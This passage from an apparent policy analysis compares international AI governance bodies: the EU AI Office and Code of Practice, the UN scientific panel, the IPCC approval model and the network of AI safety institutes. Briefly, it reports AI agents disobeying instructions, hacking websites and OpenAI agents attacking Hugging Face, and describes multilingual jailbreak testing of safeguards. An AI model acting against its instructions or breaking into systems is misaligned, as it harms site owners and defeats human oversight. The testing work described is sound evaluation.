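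etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026) reported in September that the Commission was building secure test environments to examine the most advanced models itself, and that it was in close contact with Anthropic and OpenAI about them. The Commission therefore had the right to evaluate models before its test facilities were ready. The AI Office has since appointed a lead scientific adviser for testing, and it can draw on its contacts in the network of AI safety institutes. Until it has its own facilities, though, it will have to rely heavily on contractors and on what developers choose to show it.

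### Who shaped the Code of Practice

The Act requires developers to assess and reduce systemic risks, but it doesn't specify which tests to run or who should run them. Most of that detail is in the Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published on 10 July 2025, which has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. Signing is voluntary, but a company that doesn't sign has to show in another way that it complies with the law. The Commission considers a company's commitments under the Code when setting a fine. The Code therefore determines much of what the Office now checks.

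The Office organised the drafting but left the writing to 13 independent chairs and vice-chairs, most of them academics, whom it chose in September 2024. It put Bengio in charge of the group on technical safeguards. Nearly 1,000 companies, researchers and campaigners signed up to comment. The leading developers also had separate workshops with the chairs, and campaign groups complained that this gave the developers privileged access.

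The chairs published three drafts, in November 2024, December 2024 and March 2025. One of the main arguments was over which risks every developer of an advanced model would have to assess. In their first draft, the chairs listed six:

- cyberattacks
- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons
- loss of control
- the use of AI to automate AI research
- manipulation
- large-scale discrimination

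By the third draft, the compulsory list was down to four risks. Automated AI research had become part of loss of control, and discrimination had moved to a list of risks that developers might consider. Members of the European Parliament who had negotiated the Act protested that this made the protection of fundamental rights optional. The final Code still has four risks on the compulsory list, but developers must also follow a set process to identify other systemic risks, including risks to fundamental rights.

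The chairs had a legal reason for shortening the list, since the Act defines systemic risk as specific to the most capable models, whereas quite simple software can discriminate against job applicants. Companies had also wanted a shorter list and may well have influenced the change.

Another dispute was over outside testing, which Google opposed along with parts of the copyright chapter. The chairs kept the requirement but exempted a signatory if its model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or if it has searched for qualified evaluators and found none. The second exemption is sensible while there are few qualified evaluators, but it gives developers a reason not to search hard, and the Office will have to judge whether the search was genuine.

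Governments and companies also applied pressure from outside the drafting process. Meta announced in February 2025 that it would not sign the Code as it stood. In April the US government wrote to the Commission objecting to the Code. The chairs delivered the text more than two months after its 2 May deadline. In early July the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus and the French AI developer Mistral, asked for a two-year pause in the Act. The Commission refused. It later accepted a delay for high-risk AI products, until December 2027 for some and August 2028 for others, but kept the dates for general-purpose models.

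OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral signed the Code. Meta refused, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. The Code would have been of little use to the Office if no large developer had signed, and the companies knew this, which gave them bargaining power. The chairs decided the wording, but they had to consider what the companies would accept.

The member states had much less say. The Board's formal role was to assess the finished Code, which it and the Commission declared adequate on 1 August 2025. Developers' new legal duties began the next day, so a rejection by the Board would have left them with no agreed way to comply.

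At least four of the 13 people who led the drafting now sit on the scientific panel: Bengio, Markus Anderljung, Céline Castets-Renard and Matthias Samwald. They know better than almost anyone what the Code's requirements mean, but they may find it awkward to warn the Office about a risk that the Code fails to cover.

### Regulator and promoter

Critics argue that the Office is too close to the Commission's industrial policy to judge AI companies neutrally. The work of promoting AI companies and regulating them does overlap. In autumn 2026 the Office was inviting European AI companies to present their products to a network of EU-backed innovation centres, while the Commission prepared a summit in Brussels on the wider use of AI. Virkkunen is responsible both for helping Mistral to grow and for policing it. Her title covers "Tech Sovereignty, Security and Democracy", and sovereignty here largely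 means depending less on American technology.

This could distort enforcement. The Office might go easy on a European developer or be harder on its American rivals. It might also go easy on the Americans, because the same College negotiates trade with Washington and has to consider how recalling a model would affect a tariff agreement. The nuclear agency's staff can report a problem and leave the diplomacy to the governors, but in the EU the people who test the model and the people who negotiate with its home government ultimately work for the same 27 commissioners. There have been no decisions against a developer yet, so nobody can show that any of this has happened.

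Defenders of the present arrangement argue that a separate agency, the obvious remedy, would be legally weaker. Since its 1958 *Meroni* judgment, the Court of Justice has limited how much discretion EU institutions may hand to other bodies. It relaxed this limit in 2014, when it let the EU's financial markets agency keep an emergency power to ban certain trades, but only because the law set tight conditions for using it. Deciding whether an AI model is too dangerous to sell in the EU involves much wider discretion, so an AI agency would probably have to recommend a recall and leave the decision to the Commission.

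The defenders also say that the Commission has more weight than a new agency would. It can act against the world's largest companies, and in July 2026 it fined Google a total of €890 million under another EU law, the Digital Markets Act. The fine is some evidence that fear of Washington does not always stop the Commission from acting. A new agency with a few hundred scientists would have found it harder to impose such a fine and defend it in public.

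These replies explain why the Commission should take the final decision, but not why the experts who assess the models have to work for it. For medicines, the EU already separates the assessment from the decision. Scientists at the European Medicines Agency assess a new drug and publish their assessment, and the Commission then decides whether to allow the drug on the market. It nearly always follows their advice, and must explain in detail if it intends not to. The AI Act has nothing comparable for an alert from the scientific panel, which the Office can close without publishing a reason.

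## The UN scientific panel and the Global Dialogue: assessment apart from negotiation

The EU's AI Office is part of the European Commission, which acts on its findings. The United Nations instead separated assessment from discussion in August 2025, when it set up two loosely connected bodies. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 experts, who review research on AI and write a report every year. The panel presents that report at the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a yearly meeting of up to two days where governments, companies and others discuss AI. The participants can't change the report and don't have to respond to it.

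Neither body can inspect a company or order anyone to do anything, so the pair is much weaker than the agencies in Vienna and The Hague. But it helps to show whether experts in a dual structure have more influence when governments must approve their text or when governments can't change it. Governments approve the summaries of the UN's climate science panel line by line. Governments' nominees can comment on the International AI Safety Report, a separate project that Britain started, but they don't approve it.

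### What the panel may and may not do

The UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025) says the panel's members serve three-year terms as individuals. They synthesise existing research and have no mandate to test models. Their annual report must be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive", so they can describe what a policy would probably do but not tell governments to adopt it. They can also publish short briefs on single topics. The members elect two co-chairs, one from a developed country and one from a developing country. They chose Yoshua Bengio and the Filipino journalist Maria Ressa.

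Governments can give the co-chairs their views in the General Assembly up to twice a year. At one such session on 19 June 2026, the European Union's delegate congratulated the co-chairs and looked forward to their first report (*EU Statement*, 2026).

The Dialogue has its own co-chairs, whom the General Assembly's president appoints. They choose the topics and write a summary afterwards, so governments don't negotiate a final text. The co-chairs of the second Dialogue, in New York in May 2027, must also consult governments and try to agree "common understandings" on the priorities for governing AI.

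Both bodies must stay out of military AI. The United Nations' *Terms of Reference and Modalities for the Establishment and Functioning* (2025), in a June draft, used the words "non-military domain" only to describe the earlier agreement on which the panel rests. By the July revision, negotiators had applied the limit to everything the panel and the Dialogue do. The panel has since concluded that it must also leave out the malicious use of chemical and biological technologies where that concerns the military. This line is awkward to draw because a model that can help a criminal gang break into a power network can also help an army do it. The panel may assess only the criminal risk, although the same tests would provide evidence for both.

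### Choosing the forty

The UN General Assembly adopted these terms without a vote on 26 August 2025. Governments found it harder to agree on the members. The Secretary-General had to issue an open call and propose 40 people. No more than two could share a nationality or an employer, and none could be UN staff. More than 2,600 people applied. Particle.news' *UN General Assembly Appoints 40-Member Scientific Panel on AI After Recorded Vote* reports that two UN agencies and the UN's digital office reviewed the candidates. The final list covered 37 countries, with two members each from the United States, China and Germany.

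In February 2026 the United States asked for a recorded vote on the list, according to Particle.news. According to the United Nations record, 117 states voted in favour, the United States and Paraguay voted against, and Tunisia and Ukraine abstained. The other 72 members of the Assembly did not take part. Uruguay, speaking for the main group of developing countries and China, regretted the call for a vote.

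Star Tribune's *UN approves 40-member scientific panel on the impact of artificial intelligence* quotes the American delegate, Lauren Lovelace, calling the panel "a significant overreach" and saying that AI governance was not for the UN "to dictate". This objection is weak against the panel itself, which can't dictate anything. It is stronger as a concern about the Global Dialogue, which receives the panel's reports and is supposed to produce common understandings by 2027. American allies in Europe and Asia voted for the list of members, and the two American experts took their seats despite their government's vote.

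Ukraine's objection was narrower. It abstained because of the Russian nominee's ties to state institutions, according to Particle.news. The Assembly voted on all 40 names together, so a government could not reject just one expert.

### Independent of whom

The negotiators wanted to protect the panel from governments, technology companies and the UN itself. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN’s AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* is a first-hand account of the negotiations by Tony Oweke, who represented a bloc of 134 developing countries. That bloc wanted governments to have some say over how the panel was run and a larger part in nominating experts. Richer countries fiercely opposed giving governments any way to influence the panel, and largely won. As a result, the resolution was vague. Governments could not agree on detailed principles for the panel's work, and the text doesn't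 specify who should write the panel's rules of procedure.

Nearly everyone agreed on limiting technology companies' involvement, yet four of the 40 members work mainly for large American technology firms. As a result, a few members are assessing products made by their employers or direct competitors. Excluding everyone whose main job is at such a firm, however, would have deprived the panel of some of those who know most about advanced models.

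Governments also distrusted the UN's own agencies, which compete for mandates and shrinking donations. Oweke writes that member states did not want to give the secretariat to the UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies and preferred to draw on the whole UN system. That office now coordinates the secretariat anyway. In its preliminary report, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) lists 21 people who supported its work. Nine, including the coordinator, Amandeep Singh Gill, come from the digital office, and they also handle fundraising and communications. Nine others are rapporteurs from various parts of the UN. The remaining three work for the United Nations University and help with drafting and editing, but they answer to the panel on content.

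There is no sign that the digital office steered the panel's conclusions, and the arrangement for the drafters should make such steering harder. Still, experts with other jobs depend heavily on whoever organises their meetings and raises their money. Governments tried to keep one office from having that role, but their phrase about "system-wide capacities" was too general to prevent it.

The resolution provides no new UN money for the staff and encourages donations. The first donors were Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, a private philanthropy. Tucker, Dignum and colleagues complain in *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report* (2026) that the panel named its donors but gave no amounts or conditions, and published no declarations of its members' interests. The resolution requires candidates to disclose their conflicts of interest but doesn't require anyone to publish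 the disclosures.

Tucker and colleagues say explicitly that this is not evidence of capture. *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel’s Ties* (Ahmed, 2026) goes further, alleging close ties between the panel and donors who had funded OpenAI and Anthropic. Readers could check such claims if the UN published the members' declarations.

### Five days before Geneva

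The panel first met in March 2026. The United Nations' *Amid Rising Global Tensions, Secretary-General Urges Trusted Scientific Guidance on Artificial Intelligence* reports that António Guterres told the panel's members they were in "a race against time" and that their first report would be a reference point for the Dialogue in July. The members held one three-day meeting in person and more than 60 online, and published the preliminary report on 1 July. A first comprehensive report is due in 2027 (United Nations, 2026).

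The panel warned mainly that safeguards are not keeping pace with what AI can do. It found no scientific guarantee that AI agents will obey instructions, and growing evidence that they sometimes already do not. It also described an "evidence dilemma", in which governments that wait for solid evidence may get it too late to act. The panel said it could not draw confident conclusions about AI's effect on jobs, or about how much AI helps people without state backing to make biological weapons.

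No government could alter the panel's report, which included material that governments might well have struck out in an approval session. The panel reported that the United States had 75 per cent of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China had 15 per cent. It also repeatedly contrasted the "global North" with the "global South", and governments have fought over this kind of grouping in climate science.

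Yet the experts were cautious even though no government had told them to be. Their passage on elections mentions faked recordings of "a sitting Head of State" without naming him or his country, and they identified Romania, whose court had annulled a presidential election, only in a footnote. They were less careful about the ban on prescribing. They called regular talks between developers, governments and scientists "critical" and named a UN platform as a promising place to hold them. The suggestion may be right, but it comes close to a recommendation and favours the organisation that provides their staff.

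The panel says its report represents a "broad consensus" and that no member need agree with every point. Tucker and colleagues object that the panel is supposed to record disagreement as well as agreement, and that readers can't see where the 40 members differed. The complaint is fair, and the leaks over Douma show what can happen when a secretariat presents a single view and the dissent comes out later. Tucker and colleagues also fault the panel for relying on evidence from developers and people close to them after warning about developers who assess themselves. The panel could hardly avoid this, since it has no right to test models and little independent evidence exists, but it could have marked which findings rest on such sources.

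Delegates had the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Preliminary Report* for five days before the Dialogue opened on 6 July. Its page offers the summary in all six official UN languages but the full text only in English and French. Rein Tammsaar of Estonia, a co-chair of the Dialogue, hoped for "AI's San Francisco moment", referring to the city where states signed the UN Charter in 1945.

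Xinhua's *Global conference calls for building inclusive, beneficial AI governance system* (2026) reported general calls at the meeting for cooperation and for practical measures instead of abstract ethics. It mentioned the panel's report once, to say that the panel had presented it, and did not link any of the calls to a particular finding.

The written submissions before the meeting help to explain this. EIN Presswire's *UN Global Dialogue opens with urgent call for safe and inclusive AI* describes more than 1,500 of them from governments, companies, researchers and campaigners. Most groups ranked safety first. Only governments gave first place to capacity-building, meaning the skills, computers and institutions that poorer countries need to use and govern AI. The panel had written about those gaps at length, so governments could find support in its report for what they already wanted,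 without anyone having to say whether they accepted its warning about safeguards.

### Barbados

In November 2026 the panel met in Barbados, alongside a special summit of political leaders and officials. WAM's *Noura Al Kaabi participates in Bridgetown Special Summit on AI Safety* (2026) calls this the panel's second meeting, which probably means its second in person. Goldberg says in *A Summit in Barbados Offers an Opportunity for Global Cooperation*, an interview with Gill, that the hosts did not intend the summit to negotiate rules.

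Gill said the summit came about because AI models had recently hacked into websites and acted against the goals people had given them. He added that 135 countries had mentioned AI in their speeches to the General Assembly that September, up from about 50 the year before.

The panel had warned of such behaviour on 1 July, less than two weeks before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. By September Bengio was explaining publicly how the break-in fitted what researchers had feared. The warning was quick and accurate, but Gill's account suggests that the incidents, rather than the warning, brought leaders to Barbados. The panel may have helped them understand what had happened, though nobody can separate its effect from that of the news coverage.

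At the summit, Guterres renewed his call for an international risk framework. He also said he had proposed a global fund for capacity-building, according to WAM's *UN chief urges global AI safety framework as risks outpace safeguards* (2026). The proposal was a response to the request that governments had ranked first before the Geneva meeting.

### How governments approve a climate summary

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) gives governments a much larger role. They agree on the outline of each report and nominate experts, and an elected bureau of scientists picks the authors from these nominees. The authors write a report of a thousand pages or more and revise it after other experts and governments review it. They also draft a summary for policymakers, which is the only part most ministers or their advisers will read.

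Delegates from the 195 member governments then meet the authors for about a week. A sentence of the summary goes up on a screen, and the chair asks whether anyone objects. If a delegation does, it proposes other wording, and a smaller group may leave the room to find a compromise. The authors can reject wording that contradicts the full report. Governments adopt each sentence by consensus before moving to the next. They accept the full report as a whole.

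The authors can therefore veto a false statement in the summary, but they can't stop any determined government from vetoing a true one. In the terms of the invented case at the start, the default rule is that a disputed sentence is dropped.

### The figures that disappeared in 2014

In April 2014 governments met in Berlin to approve the summary of an IPCC report on how to cut greenhouse gas emissions. Figures in the draft sorted countries into the World Bank's four income groups and showed that most of the recent growth in emissions came from upper-middle-income countries, a group that included China and Brazil.

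The 1992 UN climate treaty had divided the world differently, placing the main duty to cut emissions on a fixed list of developed countries. Governments were already negotiating what became the Paris Agreement of 2015, and that division was one of the hardest issues. A chart grouping countries by income could have suggested that China belonged among the countries with heavier duties. Several developing countries objected, and the figures were removed from the summary but stayed in the full report.

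The section on international cooperation fared worse. Robert Stavins, a Harvard economist who had led the work on the underlying chapter, wrote to the organisers afterwards that governments had deleted almost three-quarters of the section's text. Delegates had rejected anything that might hurt their position in the climate talks. Stavins thought the result was a summary by policymakers rather than for them. He blamed the procedure, which let negotiators edit an assessment of their own negotiations, and not the delegates, who were doing their job.

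Other participants debated the lesson that July in the journal Science. David Victor and two colleagues held that the old division between developed and developing countries no longer fitted the data, and that the deletions had deprived policymakers of useful information. Navroz Dubash, Marc Fleurbaey and Sivan Kartha, who had also worked on the report, replied that no way of grouping countries is neutral, because sorting emissions by region, per person or over a longer history would in each case have made a different set of countries look bad. They thought scientists should expect such objections and show the data in more than one way.

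Dubash and his colleagues are right that the draft was not purely scientific even before governments changed it. But they would have improved it by adding figures, and governments instead took figures out. A minister who read only the approved summary learned less about where emissions were growing than its drafters knew, and could not tell that anything was missing.

### Comments without approval

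The International AI Safety Report began at Britain's AI summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. The British government commissioned it and asked Bengio to chair it. According to the UK government's *International AI Safety Report* (2024), a panel with members from 30 countries, the EU, the OECD and the UN advises him on the report's development. If the experts cannot reach a consensus, the report can note the dissenting views.

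According to another UK government page, the panel "oversaw" the work, which sounds stronger. But the independent researchers who wrote the first full edition (January 2025) under Bengio stated that they had full discretion over its content. In all, 96 experts contributed to that edition, including the governments' nominees. The secretariat for the interim edition, the UK government's *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* (May 2024), consisted of officials at the UK's AI Safety Institute and Benjamin Prud'homme of Mila, the Quebec research institute that Bengio founded.

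A project with one chair can move fast. The January 2025 edition was finished in early December, shortly before OpenAI announced much better test results for a new model, o3. Before publication, Bengio added a note on what the results meant. If governments had approved the text line by line, he would have had to leave the news out or call them back to approve the note.

It also relies heavily on Bengio, who chairs this report, co-chairs the UN panel and sits on the EU's scientific panel. The UN report describes an "evidence dilemma", a term this report had already used in its January 2025 edition. Bengio is among the most cited scientists in the world, and the 39 others on the UN panel could have rejected the idea. But a government that hears the same warning from three expert bodies may think they reached it independently.

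| | Climate panel | International AI Safety Report | UN AI panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Governments' part in choosing experts | Nominate authors | Nominate advisers | Appoint members from the Secretary-General's list |
| Final say on the summary | Governments, with the authors present | Chair and writers | Panel members |
| If a government disputes a sentence | The sentence changes or drops out | It can stay, and the report can note dissent | It can stay |
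| Time needed | Six to seven years for a full cycle | About six months for the interim edition | Three months for the preliminary report |

### What approval has bought

Approval is supposed to bind governments to the text, because once they have agreed to every sentence, they can't easily dismiss it as the opinion of some scientists. The IPCC's 2018 report on global warming of 1.5°C is mixed evidence for this. Governments approved its summary in October that year, but two months later, at the UN climate talks in Poland, the United States, Saudi Arabia, Russia and Kuwait refused to let the conference "welcome" the report and offered only to "note" it.

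The approved summary stated that to keep warming to about 1.5°C, the world's carbon dioxide emissions would have to fall by about 45 per cent between 2010 and 2030 and reach net zero around 2050. Despite the quarrel, nearly 200 governments wrote almost the same numbers into a joint decision in Glasgow in 2021. They might have done so even without approving the numbers first, but their earlier approval made it hard for any delegation to claim that the numbers were new or partisan.

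Governments that take part in the IPCC's approval process can still leave the panel. In January 2026 the Trump administration announced that the United States would do so. The process itself may also be weakening, since the Council on Foreign Relations reports that approval has become harder as climate change has become more politicised.

Governments have found it easy to ignore independent experts on AI. The United States and Britain each had a nominee on the advisory panel for the International AI Safety Report. Less than two weeks after the January 2025 edition came out, the American vice-president, JD Vance, told the AI summit in Paris that he had come to talk about opportunity, not safety. Neither the United States nor Britain signed the summit's joint statement. The United States has also rejected the UN panel as a whole, so it has never had to say which of the panel's findings it thinks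 are wrong. In an approval session, it would have had to object to particular sentences in front of the scientists who wrote them.

Skipping government approval saves some time, but less than the table suggests, because the approval meeting takes only about a week. Most of the IPCC's six or seven years are spent writing and reviewing far longer reports, and the UN panel saved time partly by leaving wider consultation with outside experts until after publication. A panel could publish quickly and ask governments to approve a few pages once a year. However, AI may change between the draft and the meeting, and the two countries with the most advanced companies could each veto the sentences about them.

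Governments keep one form of control over the UN panel, since the General Assembly can decide whether the panel and the Dialogue continue. It can do this when it reviews its wider agreement on digital technology, in the session that begins in September 2027. The panel's mandate could therefore end before its members' terms do, in February 2029. The panel will publish its first comprehensive report, which governments can't edit, a few months before the 2027 session opens.

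## The network of AI safety institutes: technical cooperation without a council

Several governments run institutes that test AI models, which the UN's experts may not do. Since November 2024 these institutes have worked together in a network with ten members: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. Their staff compare methods, run joint tests and share some of what they learn. The EU takes part through its AI Office, which can legally require developers to give it access to a model, whereas the British and American institutes have to request access.

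No council of governments supervises the network. Each institute answers to its own ministers, and ministers from different countries discuss AI at summits whose hosts, guests and topics keep changing. The engineers can therefore start a project without waiting for a vote. But nobody is responsible for deciding how to respond to a test result, and a company or its home government can simply refuse to share a model with the other members.

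### From San Francisco to San Diego

Britain and the United States announced their AI safety institutes in November 2023, around the first AI summit, at Bletchley Park in England. At the second summit, in Seoul in May 2024, governments agreed to link such institutes in an International Network of AI Safety Institutes. The United States chaired the network's first meeting, in San Francisco on 20 and 21 November 2024. Kenya had joined by then. Germany and Italy had signed the Seoul agreement but took part only through the EU.

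The members set up very little institutional structure. Shortly before the meeting, Adan, Guest and Araujo (2024) wrote in *Key questions for the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* that the network had no formal procedure for admitting members or making decisions. They saw it as a gathering of separate bodies rather than a body in its own right.

The summits, meanwhile, moved on to other subjects. France called its February 2025 meeting the AI Action Summit, and India called the next one, a year later, the AI Impact Summit. Each host can set a new agenda, so a summit does not have to return to unfinished work as a council with fixed members does.

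In December 2025 the members met in San Diego, alongside the AI research conference NeurIPS, and adopted a new name, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Britain's Department for Science, Innovation & Technology said that the name reflected the network's changing priorities, and that the science of measuring AI had to keep pace with the technology. Britain also became the network's coordinator. In January 2026 a minister told the House of Lords that the British institute, now called the AI Security Institute, held this role (Parallel Parliament, *Superintelligent AI*, 2026). The members published a document of best practices for evaluation in 2026, which is on the institute's website (AI Security Institute, 2026).

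The network's new name leaves out "safety", and a network for measurement commits its members to less than a network for safety would. Governments can agree on how to count a model's successful attacks without agreeing on how many are too many. Adan and colleagues had recommended leaving out the second question, because the acceptable level of risk depends more on values than on evidence. The network produces technical findings but has no counterpart to the nuclear agency's Board, which judges compliance, so any such judgement is left to each government.

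### Two models in ten languages

The American, British and Singaporean institutes brought to San Francisco the results of a trial run in which they all tested the same model, Meta's Llama 3.1. One lesson was that small differences in method and settings could affect the scores. If two laboratories report different figures for one model, a minister can't tell whether the difference comes from the model or from how the laboratories tested it.

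Singapore, Japan and Britain led a larger exercise in February 2025, according to the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025). Institutes or government offices from Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Kenya and South Korea also took part. The participants wanted to know whether a model's safeguards, which developers build and test mostly in English, also work in other languages.

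The teams tested two models, Mistral Large from France and Google's Gemma 2, in Cantonese, English, Farsi, French, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Malay, Mandarin and Telugu. They used more than 6,000 newly translated prompts, which covered violent crime, non-violent crime, privacy, intellectual property and jailbreaks (wording meant to bypass a model's safeguards).

Suppose one English prompt is a question about how to open an account at an American bank in someone else's name. A translator puts it into Kiswahili and changes the bank to a Kenyan one so that the question makes sense locally. The testers send it to both models. Another language model and a person who speaks Kiswahili then each grade every answer as acceptable or not.

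The safeguards tended to be somewhat weaker in other languages than in English, and they were weakest against jailbreaks. The automatic grader sometimes disagreed with the human graders, and its reliability varied between languages. Human graders are slow and expensive, but an institute that relied on automatic grading alone in later tests could report a model as safe in a language where the grader is unreliable.

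The institutes prevented most differences in method by using the same categories of harm and a common set of prompts. Other differences appeared only during grading. If a model says that it can't help and then gives half of the instructions, one grader may record a refusal and another a failure. The staff compared the human and automatic grades, and recommended clearer instructions for human graders, better-tested instructions for the automatic grader, and translations that account for local culture. They did not need to vote, partly because no government had much to lose. A French company had made one of the models, but a somewhat weaker safeguard in Telugu was unlikely to cause a diplomatic dispute.

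The third exercise, published in July 2025 when the network met in Vancouver, covered AI agents, which can plan, use tools and carry out tasks. The Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains* (2025) lists the subjects as leaks of sensitive information, fraud and cybersecurity. The EU's AI Office was one of three members that ran the cybersecurity tests, according to the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025). The staff were again more interested in test methods than in the models' scores. According to the AI Security Institute, they wanted to work towards common best practices for testing agents.

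Three exercises in about eight months is a good pace for ten governments, and few councils would have approved the plans in that time. But the published lists of participants for the second and third exercises include every member except the United States, home to most of the leading developers. It remained a member and may have had other priorities.

The choice of models also made cooperation easy. Mistral and Google had published the weights of the two models in the second exercise, so any institute could run them without permission. The network has shown that its members can jointly test models that anyone can download. Testing an unreleased model is harder, because the developer has to agree first, and the developer's government may have a view on whether it should.

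### What the two governments changed

Britain and the United States both renamed their institutes in 2025. Peter Kyle, then Britain's technology secretary, announced on 14 February that the AI Safety Institute would become the AI Security Institute. It would concentrate on risks such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse, according to the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*. It would no longer deal with bias or freedom of speech. The institute also gained a criminal misuse team, shared with the Home Office, and was to work with the defence ministry's scientists.

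Kyle also said that the institute's work "won't change". That was probably true for most of the staff, who had been testing for dangerous capabilities from the start. He kept loss of control among the risks to be studied, and in *Letter AI Security Institute* he reminded the chair of a parliamentary committee that some risks might come from the models themselves and not only from people misusing them. But when the government launched the institute in 2023, it had promised to look at every risk, from bias and misinformation to loss of control. In *Remarks made by Technology Secretary Peter Kyle at the Munich Security Conference*, Kyle said that the institute's staff "are not politicians – nor should they be", which describes them fairly, although a politician had just decided which risks they would study.

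The American institute is part of the Commerce Department. In June 2025 the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. It kept the job of arranging voluntary tests with developers and looking for national security risks, such as help with hacking or biological weapons. Lutnick also told it to examine foreign AI systems for hidden weaknesses and gave it the diplomatic task of representing American interests abroad against regulation that the US government considers burdensome. British and European testers who work with the American centre on a shared method are therefore working with people whose job includes resisting some of the rules that the method might support.

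Britain reorganised its government departments again in July 2026, when a new prime minister, Andy Burnham, abolished Kyle's old department. The institute moved to the Cabinet Office, which supports the prime minister, according to the Cabinet Office's *Machinery of Government changes* (2026). The institute's chair, Ian Hogarth, warned that civil servants leave when governments reorganise them at random, according to Raconteur's *Does Burnham’s AI gamble risk UK tech ambition?*. A testing institute can't easily replace staff who leave, because AI companies compete for the same people.

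The institute's senior staff also advise on policy. Jade Leung, its chief technology officer, became the prime minister's AI adviser in August 2025 and divided her time between the two jobs, according to the government's *Appointment of Jade Leung as the Prime Minister’s AI adviser* (2025). Her work as adviser included helping Britain benefit from AI. In September 2026 she became the institute's vice-chair and security adviser to the government's AI Taskforce, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026). The Taskforce is responsible for the government's overall AI strategy, including the use of AI for economic growth.

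The institute's closeness to power has given it a hearing that most international secretariats would envy. On 29 November 2026 it sent Burnham a letter about the growing risks. The next day he read its main conclusion to a parliamentary committee: "AI capabilities could advance faster than the ability to oversee and control them". The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* reported that the institute was "highly uncertain" about this, and that Burnham quoted this doubt too. His office published the letter the same day. He also announced a cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair.

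But the prime minister did not have to publish that letter. Parliament has had less success in dealing with the institute. Liam Byrne, who chairs the House of Commons Business and Trade Committee, wrote to the institute's director, Henry de Zoete, on 7 September to complain that his committee had asked for a meeting in July and waited almost two months for a reply, which proposed a date when its members were away (Byrne 2026, *Business and Trade Committee meeting*).

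The government has given the institute more money but not the power to demand models from companies. In July 2025 a member of parliament asked whether the institute would get statutory powers. Replying for the government in *AI Security Institute*, Clark (2025) said existing regulators were best placed to regulate most AI systems at the point of use. In November 2026 Burnham was still "offering" companies the institute's expertise, according to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*. The latest budget had added £500 million for testing advanced models, cyber defence and protecting public services.

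### The model that Britain did not get

On 16 June 2026 a minister told the House of Lords that the British institute was one of only a handful of organisations with access to both of Anthropic's new models, Mythos and Fable, before their release (Hansard, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). Four days earlier, however, the US Commerce Department had ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals from both models.

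That order covered even Anthropic's foreign employees in the United States. The *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (2026), from Senator Gillibrand's office, describes how the company and the department then negotiated in private. Anthropic restored access to Mythos 5 for a set of trusted partners on 26 June, and the department lifted the remaining restrictions on 30 June. The American testing centre is part of the same department, which therefore both tests models with foreign partners and decides whether foreigners may use them.

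On 1 September Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 to approved partners only. ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* cites a Financial Times report that the company had declined to give the British institute the model for pre-release testing, though it had given similar American organisations access. It was the first Anthropic model released without the institute taking part in testing beforehand.

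De Zoete confirmed the main point in a letter to Byrne. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* quotes him as saying Anthropic had made clear that "no organisations outside of the US had access to the model". He added that the institute talked to Anthropic every day, had long-standing arrangements with the major developers and had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release. He was defending the institute's standing, since Anthropic had treated it no worse than any other non-US organisation, but he was also conceding that its close relationship with Anthropic had not got it access to the model.

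Nobody has publicly established who decided to deny Britain access to the model. Minval Politika's *Anthropic отказала Британии в доступе к новой ИИ-модели* reports an unnamed British official's claim that some of his colleagues suspected Washington had requested it. Anthropic declined to comment, but had said the week before that it was working with the US government to widen access at home and abroad. That suggests the US government had some say in who got the model, though not that it singled out Britain.

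The evidence for a wider American policy became stronger three weeks later. On 22 September Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI released two smaller versions of GPT-6. According to ITPro, Politico's sources said that the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director had asked both companies not to share the models with the British institute until US authorities had tested them. A senior American official defended this as the policy for "every new frontier model that comes out". Neither company confirmed the report to ITPro. The official's claim is hard to reconcile with the British institute's testing of Astra before its release, unless US authorities had already finished testing it.

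If the report is right, Washington wants to test models first but does not object to allies testing them later. A few weeks' delay would hardly matter to research on methods, but it can prevent allies from testing a model before release, because the company may launch it before their turn comes.

Ed Davey, the leader of the Liberal Democrats, asked Burnham about Mythos 5.1 in the House of Commons. LBC's *PM acknowledges AI ‘risks’* reported that Burnham agreed AI posed risks to national security and said it could also make the country safer. He may have had little more to offer, because Anthropic and the United States had broken no agreement and Britain had no council to complain to. Iran's refusal to admit nuclear inspectors, by contrast, was a breach that the Board could take up.

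Alex Sobel, a Labour member of parliament, has proposed a law requiring companies to submit a model for testing in Britain before deploying it there, according to the Greek news site Reporter.gr. This would give the institute more leverage over products on sale in Britain, but it would not have helped with Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic had not yet offered to anyone outside the United States.

### What the institutes tell one another

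A country that can't test a model might still learn the results from a country that has. Reporter.gr notes that the British institute did not say whether the American centre had shared its findings on Mythos 5.1. The two institutes have one of the closest relationships in the network, so the answer would show how well informal channels work when a government is being protective.

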